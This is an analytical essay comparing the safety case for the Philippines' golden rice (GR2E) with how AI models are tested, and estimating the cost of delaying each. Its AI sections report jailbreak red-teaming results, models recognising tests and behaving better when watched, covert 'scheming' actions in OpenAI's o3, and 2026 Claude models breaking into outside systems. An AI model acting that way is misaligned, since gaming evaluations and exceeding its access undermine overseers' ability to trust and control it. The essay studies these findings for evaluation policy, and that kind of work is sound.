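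A trial of this kind has been done on a different rice. *Subchronic Oral Toxicity Study of Genetically Modified Rice Rich in β-Carotene* describes a trial in which rats ate a diet of 73.5 percent modified black rice for 90 days. That rice carries genes of the same two types as golden rice. Some blood measurements differed from those of the control rats but stayed within the normal range, and the researchers found no toxic effects. This result is mildly reassuring about the pathway, but it can't show what GR2E's insertion does. A similar trial of GR2E would probably have detected a large unexpected effect but not a small one. No one has observed animals that eat GR2E for months, so the case for its long-term safety depends on knowing what the new proteins are and how quickly they break down.

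Opponents also point to an Indian study in which golden rice plants were dwarfed, with pale leaves and small heads of grain. That study, *Molecular and Functional Characterization of GR2-R1 Event Based Backcross Derived Lines*, concerns a different insertion from GR2E, the one in the Philippine permit. In GR2-R1, the new DNA landed inside a gene that helps to move a growth hormone around the plant and broke it, whereas in GR2E it lies between genes. *Development and characterization of GR2E Golden rice introgression lines* reports no abnormal plants after GR2E was crossed into three varieties.

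The Indian result is a good reason to check each insertion separately, as the Philippine rules require, but it provides very little evidence about whether GR2E is safe. GR2E very probably meets the legal test of posing no greater risk than ordinary rice, though the evidence has some gaps that further work could fill.

### How developers test AI models

GR2E differs from its parent by three genes, and scientists could test what each one makes. AI developers can't test a model part by part in this way. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside the model together, and researchers can't yet tell from those numbers everything the model will do, so they mostly have to watch how it behaves. Developers publish the results in a "system card", a report released with a new model that often runs to more than a hundred pages.

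A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something dangerous. For its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic gave people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored about 25 percent on average, while those who also had the model, with its safeguards removed, scored 63 percent. Anthropic could not rule out that the model was dangerous enough to require stronger protections under its policy, so as a precaution it added them and released the model rather than withholding it.

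Capability evaluations are most useful when a model fails them. If a model can't help build a weapon even when experts coax it, its intentions and filters matter much less. But developers are running out of tests that their models fail. Anthropic acknowledged in its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that its existing cybersecurity evaluations had become too easy for the model. To judge whether the model could soon stand in for a junior researcher, the company relied partly on asking 16 staff members, none of whom thought it could. Their opinions are useful, but they are much weaker evidence than a test score.

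Once a model has a dangerous ability, safety depends on whether its safeguards work, so developers pay people to attack them, a practice called adversarial testing or red-teaming. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, describes a large example. The team built filters to stop a model from helping with chemical and other weapons, then invited 183 people to look for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past the filters on a range of forbidden questions. The participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours looking and found none.

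Anthropic then put an improved version online for anyone to attack. This version refused far fewer harmless questions, so it was not quite the same system. Within a week, four of the 339 participants had gotten it to answer all eight test questions, and one of them had found a universal jailbreak. The first search was serious, and it was true that it found no evidence of failure, but that result was a poor guide to what a larger crowd would find.

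The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, said in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it examined. It also reported that the time its experts needed to find a jailbreak for biological misuse rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart. Seven hours of work would deter casual attackers, but probably not a determined group.

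A safety case puts such results into an argument. *Safety Cases* (2024), by Joshua Clymer and co-authors, sorts the possible arguments into four kinds. A developer can argue that the model is unable to cause a disaster, that outside controls would stop it if it tried, that it would behave well even without those controls, or that trustworthy AI advisers have vouched for it. Each argument needs different evidence. For instance, a clean record in red-teaming supports a claim about controls but is nearly irrelevant to a claim that the model is unable to cause a disaster.

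In October 2025, five months after releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic published something close to a safety case, a pilot report on the risk that the model would sabotage human work in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic judged the risk to be very low but not completely negligible. METR, an independent evaluator, agreed with the conclusion but disputed parts of the reasoning. The report is an unusually candid attempt to provide evidence that the risk is acceptable.

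### What 3,000 clean tests can show

Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of its uses, and testers try it n times on uses drawn at random. The chance that they see no failures is (1 − p)^n. If they see none, the 95 percent upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5 percent. For large n, the bound is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

If a model has no failures in 3,000 tests, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.1 percent. A model that failed at that rate would fail about 1,000 times in a million uses. The true rate may be much lower, or zero, but testers can't determine that from these results. They would need three million tests without a failure to lower the bound to one in a million.

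The same arithmetic applies to the mouse test. All ten mice survived, but that result is compatible with a dose that kills up to 26 percent of mice. (With so few animals, the exact bound is a little under 3/n.) The test is still persuasive because the mice received 115,000 times the human dose. A protein that kills no more than about a quarter of mice at that dose is very unlikely to poison anyone at the human dose.

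Like toxicologists, AI testers can exaggerate conditions, for example by removing a model's safeguards or hiring experts to attack it for weeks. But toxicologists know roughly how harm falls as a dose gets smaller, and nobody has a comparable curve for AI. If a model withstands a week of expert attack, testers have no factor for converting that result into a failure rate among ordinary users.

The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. If a developer makes 3,000 prompts by rewording 30 scenarios, and the model handles each scenario the same way however it is worded, the developer has in effect run 30 tests, and the bound is about 10 percent. Malicious users break the second assumption because they don't pick their uses at random. If each attempt at an attack has a 0.1 percent chance of working, someone who makes 1,000 separate attempts, which a program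 can do in an afternoon, has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

Clean tests are strong evidence against common failures, and a bound of 0.1 percent on the failure rate is enough for a model that drafts restaurant menus. But laws on frontier AI are mostly about rare disasters, and clean tests are weak evidence against those. A developer therefore needs a further argument, such as one based on limits to what the model can access.

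### Why a model is harder to test than a crop

People do only a few things with rice, such as boiling it, grinding it into flour or feeding the bran to animals, so an assessor can list nearly all the ways it might end up in someone's food. But people may use the same AI model to write software, ask about a rash and run a company's accounts. Customers can also connect the model to tools its developer never tried, so testing every combination is impossible.

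Users also change their behavior in response to the model. Jailbreakers share methods that work, while honest users change more slowly and perhaps more dangerously. A nurse who checks every answer in the first week may check one in ten after six months of good answers, so the same error rate does more harm. A test before release can't measure this because users haven't yet come to trust the model. Crops have a milder version of this problem, as when farmers in Mindanao crossed modified feed corn with their white corn.

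One difficulty is that a model, unlike GR2E, may behave differently because it recognises a test. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) reported that the model voiced suspicion that it was being tested in about 13 percent of the transcripts from an automated audit. When researchers suppressed the internal patterns linked to that suspicion, the model misbehaved more often on some tests, so at least part of its good behaviour depended on recognising the test.

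OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, trained models not to act covertly. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) reports that the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But the training also made the model more likely to remark that it was being tested, and the researchers showed that this awareness itself reduces covert actions. It is therefore unclear how much of the improvement would persist in ordinary use.

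The opposite mistake is also possible. In 2026, Claude models broke into outside systems, and behaviour meant for a simulation affected real organisations.

Developers can respond by making tests more realistic, reading the model's written reasoning or monitoring the model after release. These measures all help, but the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

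This difficulty undermines the 3/n calculation, and more tests can't fix it, because the bound applies only to the conditions that testers sampled. If a model behaves well whenever it detects a test, three million clean tests may reveal nothing about its behaviour elsewhere. No one has shown that current models do this consistently, and the Sonnet 4.5 results suggest a partial effect. A developer who relies on a clean record still has to give some reason to think that the model could not detect the tests, or that detecting them did not change its behaviour.

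### Older models and human workers as the baseline

The golden rice assessors only had to compare GR2E with ordinary rice, which people have eaten for thousands of years, so they never had to say how safe is safe enough. A new AI model has no such counterpart, but one could argue that the model it replaces and the person who would otherwise do the job are passable substitutes.

Comparing a model with its ordinary counterpart works when the task is well defined. A hospital that wants to use a model to translate discharge instructions can give the same hundred documents to the model and to its human translators, and have a bilingual doctor count the serious errors without knowing who wrote each translation. The hospital can then learn whether the model makes fewer serious errors, without having to show that it makes none. Anthropic's weapons-planning trial made the same kind of comparison,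 with the internet as the counterpart. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and co-authors, recommends this approach for openly released models. It calls on researchers to measure marginal risk, which is the risk that a model adds to what people can already do with existing tools.

Comparing a new model with the previous one works less well for releasing a general model to the public. The previous model is a fair benchmark for the things it could do, but the worry about a new model is usually something the old one could not do at all. For those new abilities, the comparison only confirms that the risk has gone up.

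An older model also lacks the long history that makes rice a good benchmark. It may have been in use for six months, with nobody tracking most of the consequences. Developers also replace their models often, so the benchmark keeps changing. If each model is allowed to be 10 percent riskier than the last, because a difference that small is within measurement error, the risk after ten releases is about 2.6 times the original. Regulators could avoid this by comparing every new model with the same old one, just as crop assessors keep using unmodified rice. They would have to choose a model whose risks they accept and keep it available for testing.

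Human workers don't drift in this way, and their mistakes vary from person to person, whereas a thousand copies of one model can all make the same mistake on the same day. Low cost can also increase the total number of errors. If a model makes half as many errors per document as a human translator, but people use it to translate ten times as many documents because it is cheap, there will be five times as many errors. This may well be worthwhile, since most of those documents would otherwise have gone untranslated. But a comparison of error rates can't establish that, because it leaves out the value of the extra translations.

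## What is lost while a beneficial technology is withheld

Delaying a technology causes a loss only if it would have helped people more during the delay than whatever they use instead. The loss is N × c × e × d, where N is the number of people who have the problem, c is the share of them the technology would reach, e is how much it would help each person it reached, and d is the length of the delay. Suppose a disease kills 1,000 people a year, and a new drug would reach 30 percent of patients and prevent half of their deaths. Delaying the drug by two years would then result in 300 more deaths.

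Because the estimate of the loss multiplies reach by effect per person, overestimating both by a factor of two overstates the loss fourfold. The effect per person is the easiest to get wrong, because it is the difference between how someone would fare with the technology and without it. A child who already takes vitamin A capsules gains little from golden rice, however much beta-carotene it contains.

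New technologies spread slowly, so few people lose anything in the first year of a ban. But if a two-year ban delays the whole rollout by two years, people the technology would have reached in year ten have to wait until year twelve. The total loss eventually equals two years of benefit at full scale, unless the problem shrinks or something better comes along first.

### Vitamin A deficiency in the Philippines

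In the government's 2023 nutrition survey, 13.9 percent of children aged six months to five years were deficient in vitamin A, according to an official release that FlipScience reprinted. The rate was 7.0 percent for school-age children and 4.1 percent for pregnant women. The petitioners' experts described the problem in court as "moderate", which is the World Health Organization's standard term for a rate from 10 to just under 20 percent.

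Rates of vitamin A deficiency differ widely by household income and province. The previous survey, from 2018 and 2019, found that 15.5 percent of young children were deficient, compared with 22.4 percent of those in the poorest fifth of households, according to BusinessMirror's *DOST-FNRI 1 of 6 PHL kids most affected by vitamin A deficiency* (2021). Rates ranged from 1 percent in some provinces to 40 percent in others, according to *Vitamin A intakes and status of school-aged children in high-risk areas*.

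According to that study, the national rate for young children was 40 percent in 2003 and has fallen since then because of high-dose capsules and fortified foods. Cooking oil and wheat flour must now contain added vitamin A. The rice's developers, Zagado, Romero and colleagues (2026), write in *Pilot deployment of beta carotene-enriched rice (Golden Rice) in the Philippines* that the rate has not significantly improved in the past decade. The two accounts can both be right if most of the fall came before then.

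Even the current rate may overstate deficiency. Surveys diagnose deficiency by measuring retinol, a form of vitamin A, in the blood, and infections temporarily lower it. The study of schoolchildren also measured inflammation in 471 children from three high-risk areas. Adjusting for it reduced the share who were deficient from 13.6 percent to 4.9 percent. The national surveys don't adjust for inflammation. If younger children needed a similar correction, their rate would be about 5 percent. But more than half of the schoolchildren still had deficient or marginal levels after the adjustment, so many of them could have benefited from more vitamin A.

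### Three estimates of the benefit

Zimmermann and Qaim (2002), in *Projecting the Benefits of Golden Rice in the Philippines*, had to guess most of their inputs, because the rice was still in the laboratory. They multiplied each rate of disease by (1 − E × C), where E is the share of cases the rice would prevent among people who ate it and C is the share of deficient people's rice that it would replace. They calculated E from a curve on which extra vitamin A helps most when a person has least. Then they ran two scenarios:

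| | Pessimistic | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|
| Beta-carotene per gram of rice | 1.6 micrograms | 3.0 micrograms |
| Beta-carotene lost after harvest | 25 percent | None |
| Beta-carotene the body needs to make one unit of vitamin A | 12 units | 6 units |
| Uptake (C) | 40 percent | 60 percent |
| Deaths prevented per year | 152 | 941 |
| Cases of blindness prevented per year | 1,514 | 8,738 |
| Healthy years of life gained per year | 23,351 | 137,220 |

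With each healthy year valued at $1,000, the benefit came to between $23 million and $137 million a year. *Potential health benefits of Golden Rice* (Zimmermann and Qaim, 2004) later gave a lower range of $16 million to $88 million.

About 60 percent of the healthy years in the 2002 version came from pregnant and breastfeeding women, nearly all of it from avoided eye disease and blindness. The rates of serious eye disease among these women were mostly expert estimates. According to the study of schoolchildren, the Philippines has since virtually eliminated blindness caused by poor nutrition. Much of the benefit projected in 2002 is therefore no longer available.

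The best-known estimate of the cost of delay is for India. Wesseler and Zilberman (2014), in *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*, calculated that ten years without the rice had cost the country at least 1.4 million healthy years of life, or about 2 million without discounting later years. They took the pessimistic scenario of an earlier Indian study, in which the rice would save about 204,000 healthy years annually. That is roughly 9 percent of the harm vitamin A deficiency does in India, so low uptake and a weak effect are already built in. (They put the beta-carotene in the various versions of the rice at anywhere from 1.6 to 35 micrograms per gram.)

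The weak point is Wesseler and Zilberman's assumption that farmers could have had the rice in 2002. Zimmermann and Qaim, writing in 2002, expected it to be ready in 2007, after three years of breeding and three of testing. Counting the loss from 2007 would halve the undiscounted total. Wesseler and Zilberman (2016), in *Golden Rice*, replied to critics that experienced breeders had expected 2002, and that regulation had slowed the work by making it too expensive to test several genetic insertions at once. The complaint about regulation is fair, but it doesn't show that farmers could have had a finished variety in 2002.

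They also calculated that, to justify the delay, an Indian government that carefully weighed costs and benefits would have had to believe there were at least $199 million a year in additional costs. The figure doesn't measure what anybody lost.

In *Biofortified β-carotene rice improves vitamin A intake*, De Moura, Moursi and colleagues (2016) asked the narrower question of how many people would still get too little vitamin A in their food. They used surveys of what women and young children ate in Bangladesh, Indonesia and the Philippines, and simulated replacing all the rice eaten by randomly chosen people with golden rice. They varied uptake from 10 to 70 percent and the rice's beta-carotene content from 4 to 20 micrograms per gram.

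Without golden rice, 43 percent of Filipino children aged one to three got too little vitamin A. In the scenario with the most beta-carotene in the rice and the highest uptake, that share would fall to about 16 percent. With 4 micrograms of beta-carotene per gram of rice, the improvement in Indonesia and the Philippines would range from 2 to 23 percentage points, depending on uptake.

The low end turned out to be realistic. In the Philippine pilot, Zagado and colleagues measured average levels of 3.45 to 5.45 micrograms of beta-carotene and related pigments per gram. That is well above what Zimmermann and Qaim assumed, but far below the 35 micrograms per gram in the best laboratory lines. The random choice of people is a bigger problem, because the families who would buy the rice may not be the ones who need it.

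### Reasons to think the loss is small

The strongest reason is that capsules and fortified foods already exist and work. Some Filipino children even get a lot of vitamin A from several sources at once. Engle-Stone, Miller and colleagues (2022), in *Filipino Children with High Usual Vitamin A Intakes*, found that these children had elevated body stores of the vitamin, though without clear signs of poisoning. Golden rice would not help them. Wesseler and Zilberman partly accept this argument. They said they chose India because they expected vitamin A deficiency to last longer there, and named the Philippines as a place where other methods had reduced it. Their figure for India is therefore weak evidence about Filipino children.

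But Zimmermann and Qaim found the existing programmes less effective for the poor in remote rural areas. Those families might benefit most from an enriched staple.

As critics also point out, beta-carotene breaks down in storage. De Moura and colleagues report losses of up to half in the first two weeks at room temperature, after which the level stabilises. The pilot's measurements already reflect much of this loss, because Zagado and colleagues tested rice that had been stored in its husks for two months. Milled rice that sits in a shop may lose more.

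The evidence so far suggests that Filipinos would accept yellow rice, although they mostly eat white rice. In the pilot, 97 percent of 694 households said they would include golden rice in their diet, but they had just received five free kilograms of rice from the interviewers' programme and may have answered out of politeness. The shop trial provides better evidence. Fourteen retailers sold the rice at about the price of ordinary rice, and all of them were willing to stock it again.

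Getting golden rice to the children who need it is harder. Glover, Kim and Stone (2020) point out in *Golden Rice and technology adoption theory* that many families at risk don't grow rice, or are unlikely to adopt the varieties that carry the new trait, so they would depend on commercial farmers choosing to plant it. Stone interviewed and surveyed more than 115 farmers in Nueva Ecija and saw no clear path from the fields to poor children, according to WashU's *No clear path for Golden Rice to reach consumers*. The developers plan to use government feeding and seed programmes, which could solve this. But a feeding programme that can give a child golden rice could also give her a vitamin A capsule, so the rice adds most where it is sold in ordinary shops and grown in family fields.

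Finally, opponents may not have caused most of the earlier delay. Glenn Davis Stone, an anthropologist, and Dominic Glover, a rice researcher, found little evidence that activists were to blame. Stone said in 2016 that the rice "simply has not been successful in test plots" (excerpted in Genetic Literacy Project, *Anti-GMO activists can't be blamed for Golden Rice's unfulfilled promise*, 2016). Protesters destroyed one plot in 2013, but they did not cause the low yields of GR2R, the earlier insertion.

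### The loss from the ruling itself

The court can't be responsible for anything lost before April 2024. The developers had spent much of the time since the 2021 permit multiplying seed. Planting grew from 1.33 hectares of seed plots in early 2022 to 117 hectares of farm production in the 2023 wet season. By the end of 2023, the developers had reached 1,305 households.

The developers' targets give some idea of what would have come next. Zagado and colleagues list 100,000 households for 2024, 160,000 for 2025 and 300,000 for 2026, rising to a million in 2030. A million is about half of the households they count as deficient. No one has published a careful estimate of the deaths caused by missing those targets, but the figures above allow a rough one:

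1. The area planned for 2024 to 2026 adds up to about 75,500 hectares. At 3.5 tonnes per hectare, which was the pilot's average in one season, and with 65 percent of the weight left after milling, that gives about 172,000 tonnes of rice.
2. A family of five who each eat 250 grams a day needs 456 kilograms a year. The planned rice would therefore have fed about 377,000 families for one year, or 19 percent of the two million deficient households.
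3. Zimmermann and Qaim's figures imply about 3,050 child deaths a year from vitamin A deficiency when 38 percent of children were deficient. If deaths have fallen in proportion, a rate of 13.9 percent means about 1,120.
4. With the beta-carotene levels measured in the pilot, their formula says that the rice would prevent between 38 and 84 percent of those deaths among children who ate it. The lower figure assumes that the body needs 12 units of beta-carotene to make one of vitamin A. The higher one assumes 3.8, the ratio De Moura and colleagues used.

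Multiplying these gives between 80 and 180 children's deaths by the end of 2026.

This estimate could easily be too high. Capsules may have cut deaths faster than they cut deficiency, and the targets were very ambitious for a programme that had reached 1,305 households. The seed also wasn't quite ready. Stone said after the ruling that PhilRice was still breeding it to certified standard, according to GMWatch, and Zagado and colleagues confirm that the certification guidelines still need approval.

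On the other hand, the estimate leaves out nonfatal illness and covers only the first years of the rollout, when it would still be small. At the planned peak of a million households, the same method gives 210 to 470 deaths prevented per year. If the ruling has pushed the entire plan back, each year of delay will eventually mean about that many deaths that golden rice would have prevented, assuming deficiency hasn't fallen further by then.

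*Thousands of children could die after court backs campaign group* reported scientists' warning that tens of thousands of children could die as a result of the ruling. Even at 470 a year, deaths in the Philippines alone would take more than two decades to reach 10,000. The warning is more plausible if the ruling also discourages the approval of golden rice in countries such as India, where many more children are deficient in vitamin A.

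Some of the larger numbers in this debate come from calculations that leave out steps. Bjørn Lomborg, in a column for Project Syndicate, described the harm of delay as not providing more vitamin A to eight million children over 12 years. That figure is the number of children in need (N), and it doesn't measure how many the rice would have reached or helped.

### A 90-day wait for a new AI model

When a developer holds back a new AI model, people keep using the old one. The loss is therefore only the extra benefit the new model would have provided during the delay.

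Suppose doctors use an AI model as a second opinion in 10 million consultations a year. Without a model, they would miss a serious condition in 40 of every 10,000 consultations. With the existing model they miss 20, and with a new, unreleased model they would miss 15. All the doctors would switch to the new model on the day of its release.

About 2.5 million consultations take place in 90 days. The new model would have prevented 5 missed diagnoses per 10,000 consultations, so the wait results in about 1,230 more missed diagnoses. Comparing the new model with no model at all would give 25 per 10,000, or about 6,160, which overstates the loss fivefold.

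If we drop the assumption that everyone switches at once, the loss depends on when hospitals can start testing a new model. If they need three months to check it before they trust it, and can do so during the wait, the wait causes no loss. If they can start checking only after release, the wait causes the full loss of 1,230. A rule that gave hospitals early access for testing could therefore prevent much of the loss without shortening the wait.

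The loss also depends on whether the wait delays later models. If the next model arrives on schedule, the loss from this wait ends when it arrives. If every later model is also 90 days late, the loss continues, and it grows if later models bring larger improvements. Amodei's proposed waiting period could cause this continuing loss, because it would slow work on later models.

These numbers are invented, and the answer depends almost entirely on how much better the new model is than the old one. If it only writes slightly better marketing emails, almost nothing is lost by waiting 90 days. But a great many people could die because of the same delay if the new model could design a working treatment for a common cancer when the old one couldn't, though the treatment would still have to go through trials.

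### Estimates for slower AI progress

A few economists and philosophers have tried to estimate what is at stake in AI progress as a whole. Their figures differ enormously and cover much bigger delays than one late release.

One of the lower estimates, from the economist Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), is that AI would raise American productivity by at most 0.66 percent over ten years. If the gain came evenly, delaying all of it by 90 days would leave output about 0.016 percent lower than without the delay. In an economy of $30 trillion, roughly the size of the American one, that is about $5 billion a year. Acemoglu relied on early studies of AI assistants and on estimates of how many tasks AI could affect. Models can now do far more, so his figure is almost certainly too low.

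The Stanford economist Charles Jones considered a much more powerful technology in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). In his main example he assumes, but does not forecast, that AI raises economic growth to 10 percent a year. If growth without AI would be 2 percent, a 90-day delay leaves incomes about 2 percent lower than they would otherwise be for as long as the fast growth lasts. In the same $30 trillion economy, that is about $600 billion a year, more than a hundred times the figure based on Acemoglu's estimate.

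Jones also shows why income is a poor measure of the loss. The richer people are, the less they gain from another dollar, so they may lose less from a delay to very fast growth than the lost income suggests. Extra years of life don't lose their value in the same way. If AI would lead to cures, most of the loss from delay could be in lives rather than goods.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom supposes that superintelligent AI could cut everyone's risk of dying to that of a healthy 20-year-old. People would then live about 1,400 years on average, whereas the average person alive today has about 40 years left. He compares building superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die. About 60 million people die each year, so if superintelligence worked and prevented all these deaths, a 90-day delay would lead to about 15 million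 deaths.

Like Lomborg's eight million, that figure includes everyone affected and is accurate only if the technology reaches and cures them all. Vitamin A capsules are cheap and have existed for decades, yet some children in remote villages still don't get them. A cure for ageing would have to pass through laboratories, trials, factories and clinics, so some people would die waiting for it even if the AI arrived tomorrow.

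In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI's effects depend on how fast people and organisations can adopt it, and that adoption is much slower than the pace of new models. If they are right, many short delays to new models would do little harm, because users would not have been ready for the models any sooner. Their argument is weaker for AI that does research, since the developer can use such a model on the day it finishes training.

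A second objection concerns who counts. Bostrom's 2026 paper considers only people who are already alive, and they will all die eventually if nothing changes. In "Astronomical Waste" (2003) he had counted everyone who might ever live, and concluded that even a small reduction in the risk of extinction was worth an extremely long delay. So the same philosopher gives very different prices for delay depending on whose lives he includes. (How to set such losses against the risks is a separate question.)

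Neither objection shows that delay is harmless. If advanced AI would save even 1 percent of the people who now die each year, a 90-day delay would result in about 150,000 preventable deaths. The larger estimates are exaggerated, but it would be wrong to treat the loss as zero for that reason.

### Why deaths from delay are hard to see

Vitamin A deficiency is rarely recorded as a cause of death, because the children it weakens die of measles or diarrhoea. Some children with enough vitamin A die of measles too, so nobody can identify a particular child whom golden rice would have saved. If a child had died after eating the rice, the public would have known the child's name and face, and someone would probably have sued.

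In "The Life You Save May Be Your Own" (1968), the economist Thomas Schelling wrote that people will give generously to save one girl who needs an operation, but hardly react to news that a lower hospital budget will cause a few more deaths. The victims of delay are nearly always unidentified, like those hospital patients.

Officials notice which mistakes get them into trouble. In 1974 Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA, said he could not find one case in which a congressional committee had investigated the agency for failing to approve a new drug. He said hearings that criticised its approvals were too frequent to count. A regulator who could block AI models would face the same pressure, because patients harmed by a released model can complain, but those whose illness an unreleased model would have caught don't know that it existed.

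Some harms from release are hard to see, though. The painkiller Vioxx raised the risk of heart attacks, which are so common that no patient could tell whether the drug had caused theirs. It stayed on sale for five years. An AI model that made doctors slightly less careful could cause harm that is just as hard to trace. AI developers also have good commercial reasons to publicise the benefits that would be lost in a delay, unlike vitamin A-deficient children in Northern Samar.

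Researchers found the problem with Vioxx by comparing people who took it with people who didn't, and the same method can show what is lost when a technology is withheld. The study of Filipino schoolchildren was done to prepare for a randomised trial that would enrol up to 1,000 children and give some of them golden rice at school. An AI developer could run a similar trial during a 90-day wait by giving the new model to a randomly chosen half of a group of hospitals and counting the missed diagnoses in both halves.

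## When waiting is worth its cost

Suppose a technology, once released, does harm H with probability p and otherwise brings a benefit B, while withholding it brings neither. The expected value of release is (1 − p)B − pH, which is positive when p is below B/(B + H). This threshold is 50 percent when the harm would be as large as the benefit, and 1 percent when the harm would be 99 times as large.

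Demanding certainty that a technology is safe means requiring p, the probability of harm, to be zero. The threshold for p is zero only if the benefit B is zero or the harm H is infinite, so the demand makes sense only if the technology is useless or its possible harm is unlimited. People can also demand certainty by accident. The golden rice judges never weighed how the rice might help children, which amounts to setting B to zero, and then any doubt about safety is enough to stop the crop.

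The formula is crude because it adds up gains and losses without regard to who gets them, and it counts a million deaths as a million times as bad as one. Still, anyone who wants a stricter standard can say which numbers they would change.

### A crop and a dangerous model

In an example with invented numbers, a crop like golden rice would prevent 2,000 children's deaths over ten years. The bad outcome is that the crop is a slow poison that nobody detects until it has killed 20,000 people, which is far worse than anything a witness described in the Philippine case. Waiting would save more lives on average only if the probability of that outcome were above 2,000/22,000, or about 9 percent.

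Now take an AI model, also with invented numbers, that would save 10,000 lives through better medical advice before its successor replaces it. It might also help somebody make and release a virus that kills 10 million people. The threshold is about 0.1 percent, some ninety times lower. Changing the assumptions moves both thresholds a long way:

| Case | Lives saved | Deaths if it goes wrong | Highest acceptable probability |
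|---|---|---|---|
| Crop | 2,000 | 20,000 | 9.1 percent |
| Crop, if capsules already reach most of the children | 200 | 20,000 | 1.0 percent |
| Crop, if doctors notice the poison early | 2,000 | 2,000 | 50 percent |
| AI model | 10,000 | 10 million | 0.1 percent |
| AI model that also speeds up a cancer treatment | 100,000 | 10 million | 1.0 percent |
| AI model that could kill everyone alive | 10,000 | 8 billion | About 1 in 800,000 |

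Given what scientists know about the new proteins in GR2E, the chance that it is a slow poison is very probably well under 1 percent. The crop would still pass if its benefit were only a tenth as large.

Whether expert disagreement is a reasonable ground for stopping a technology also depends on the stakes. If nine of ten equally credible experts see no danger and the tenth puts the chance of disaster at 5 percent, the average estimate is 0.5 percent. That is low enough to release the crop but five times too high for the AI model.

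Verbal standards hide the same difference. Someone who is 99 percent sure of safety has easily met the standard for the crop, but would be taking ten times too much risk with the model. (The probability here covers the model's whole period of use, so tests that limit the failure rate to 0.1 percent per use come nowhere near meeting the threshold.)

### Deadlier diseases, looser thresholds

Researchers have used real data to calculate thresholds for drug approval. A drug that does not work has a 2.5 percent chance of passing a conventional clinical trial. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, asked what that chance should be to minimize the total harm from approving useless drugs and rejecting good ones. The answer was between 23.9 and 27.8 percent for pancreatic cancer, which usually kills and has few treatments, and between 1.2 and 1.5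 percent for prostate cancer.

Montazerhodjat and Lo's 2015 working paper, *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, scored the severity of each disease from 0 to 1, based on how many patients it kills and how badly it disables the rest. Pancreatic cancer scored 0.71 and prostate cancer 0.05, while the side effects of a typical treatment scored 0.07. Rejecting a drug that works for pancreatic cancer therefore does about ten times as much harm per patient as approving one that doesn't, whereas for prostate cancer it does slightly less. The best trial for pancreatic cancer was smaller, with 1,027 patients in each group instead of 2,414, because every extra patient delays the drug for everyone else.

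These percentages are tolerated rates of approving a drug that does nothing, so they can't be used directly in B/(B + H). But the calculation uses the same reasoning, and it shows that a single threshold for all drugs is too strict for some patients and too lax for others. The same would be true of a single threshold for all AI models or all modified crops.

The comparison with cancer drugs is limited because the patient who takes a risky drug is also the one who might benefit from it. If an AI model helps someone start an epidemic, most of the people who die will never have used the model. Similarly, an organic farmer who loses certification because of golden rice may have well-fed children who don't need it. One could reasonably want a lower threshold when the risk falls on other people.

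### What a delay can buy

So far the choice has been between releasing a technology and never releasing it. Regulators can usually also wait and find out more.

Suppose a one-year study would settle whether the crop is poisonous. Waiting for the result would mean about 200 children die who would have been saved by releasing the crop now. If the probability of poison is 2 percent, releasing the crop now would cause an expected 400 deaths from poisoning, so waiting is worth it. If the probability is 0.1 percent, the expected number is 20, and waiting would lead to ten times as many deaths as it prevents. The expected deaths from waiting and from releasing now are equal when the probability is about 1 percent.

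That figure comes from the same formula, with the benefit lost during the wait replacing the whole benefit. A short delay is therefore much easier to justify than a ban. If the probability of harm is between 1 and 9 percent, releasing the crop is better than banning it, but studying it for a year is better still. For the AI model, a 90-day wait that loses a quarter of the benefit is worthwhile if the probability of disaster is above 0.025 percent, provided the testing shows whether the model would cause one.

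Waiting for tests is often not worthwhile. If the tests never raise a false alarm, waiting can be worthwhile only if their chance of catching a danger that is really there is greater than the fraction of the benefit lost by waiting. If a 90-day wait loses a quarter of the benefit, for example, the tests must have more than a one-in-four chance of catching the danger. With weaker tests, a developer who should have released the model before the wait should have done so without waiting, and one who should have withheld it should still withhold it after a clean result. Waiting to rerun tests that the model can recognise may not meet this condition.

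Economists call the gain from keeping a decision open "option value". Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher introduced the idea (they called it quasi-option value) in "Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility" (1974). Their example was land that someone could develop now or later but never restore. Analysts usually evaluate such a project by replacing its uncertain future benefits with their average. This ignores the chance to learn more before choosing, so it makes immediate development look better than it is. Fisher (1997) admits in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* that generations of analysts, himself included, made this mistake.

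In the crop example with a 2 percent risk, the option value is 400 lives, the expected loss an official can avoid by waiting for the study's results before deciding. Without a study, the official would release the crop next year anyway, and the option value would be zero. An OECD text on cost-benefit analysis likewise says that uncertainty and irreversibility justify a delay only when there is an opportunity to gather information. The golden rice ruling did badly by this standard because it also froze new laboratory research.

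Option value is also only one consideration in deciding whether to wait. In reply to a critic, Fisher and Hanemann (1985) pointed out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher themselves wrote that an irreversible action may still be worth taking. The critic's harder objection was that people can sometimes learn about a project only by starting it. An oil company has to drill to find out how much oil lies under the seabed. Fisher and Hanemann agreed that this strengthens the case for some development, but thought it was not typical of environmental disputes. A biologist, for example, can find out whether a forest's plants have medical uses without cutting down the forest.

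### Two models of AI adoption

Economists who study AI now disagree on almost exactly this point.

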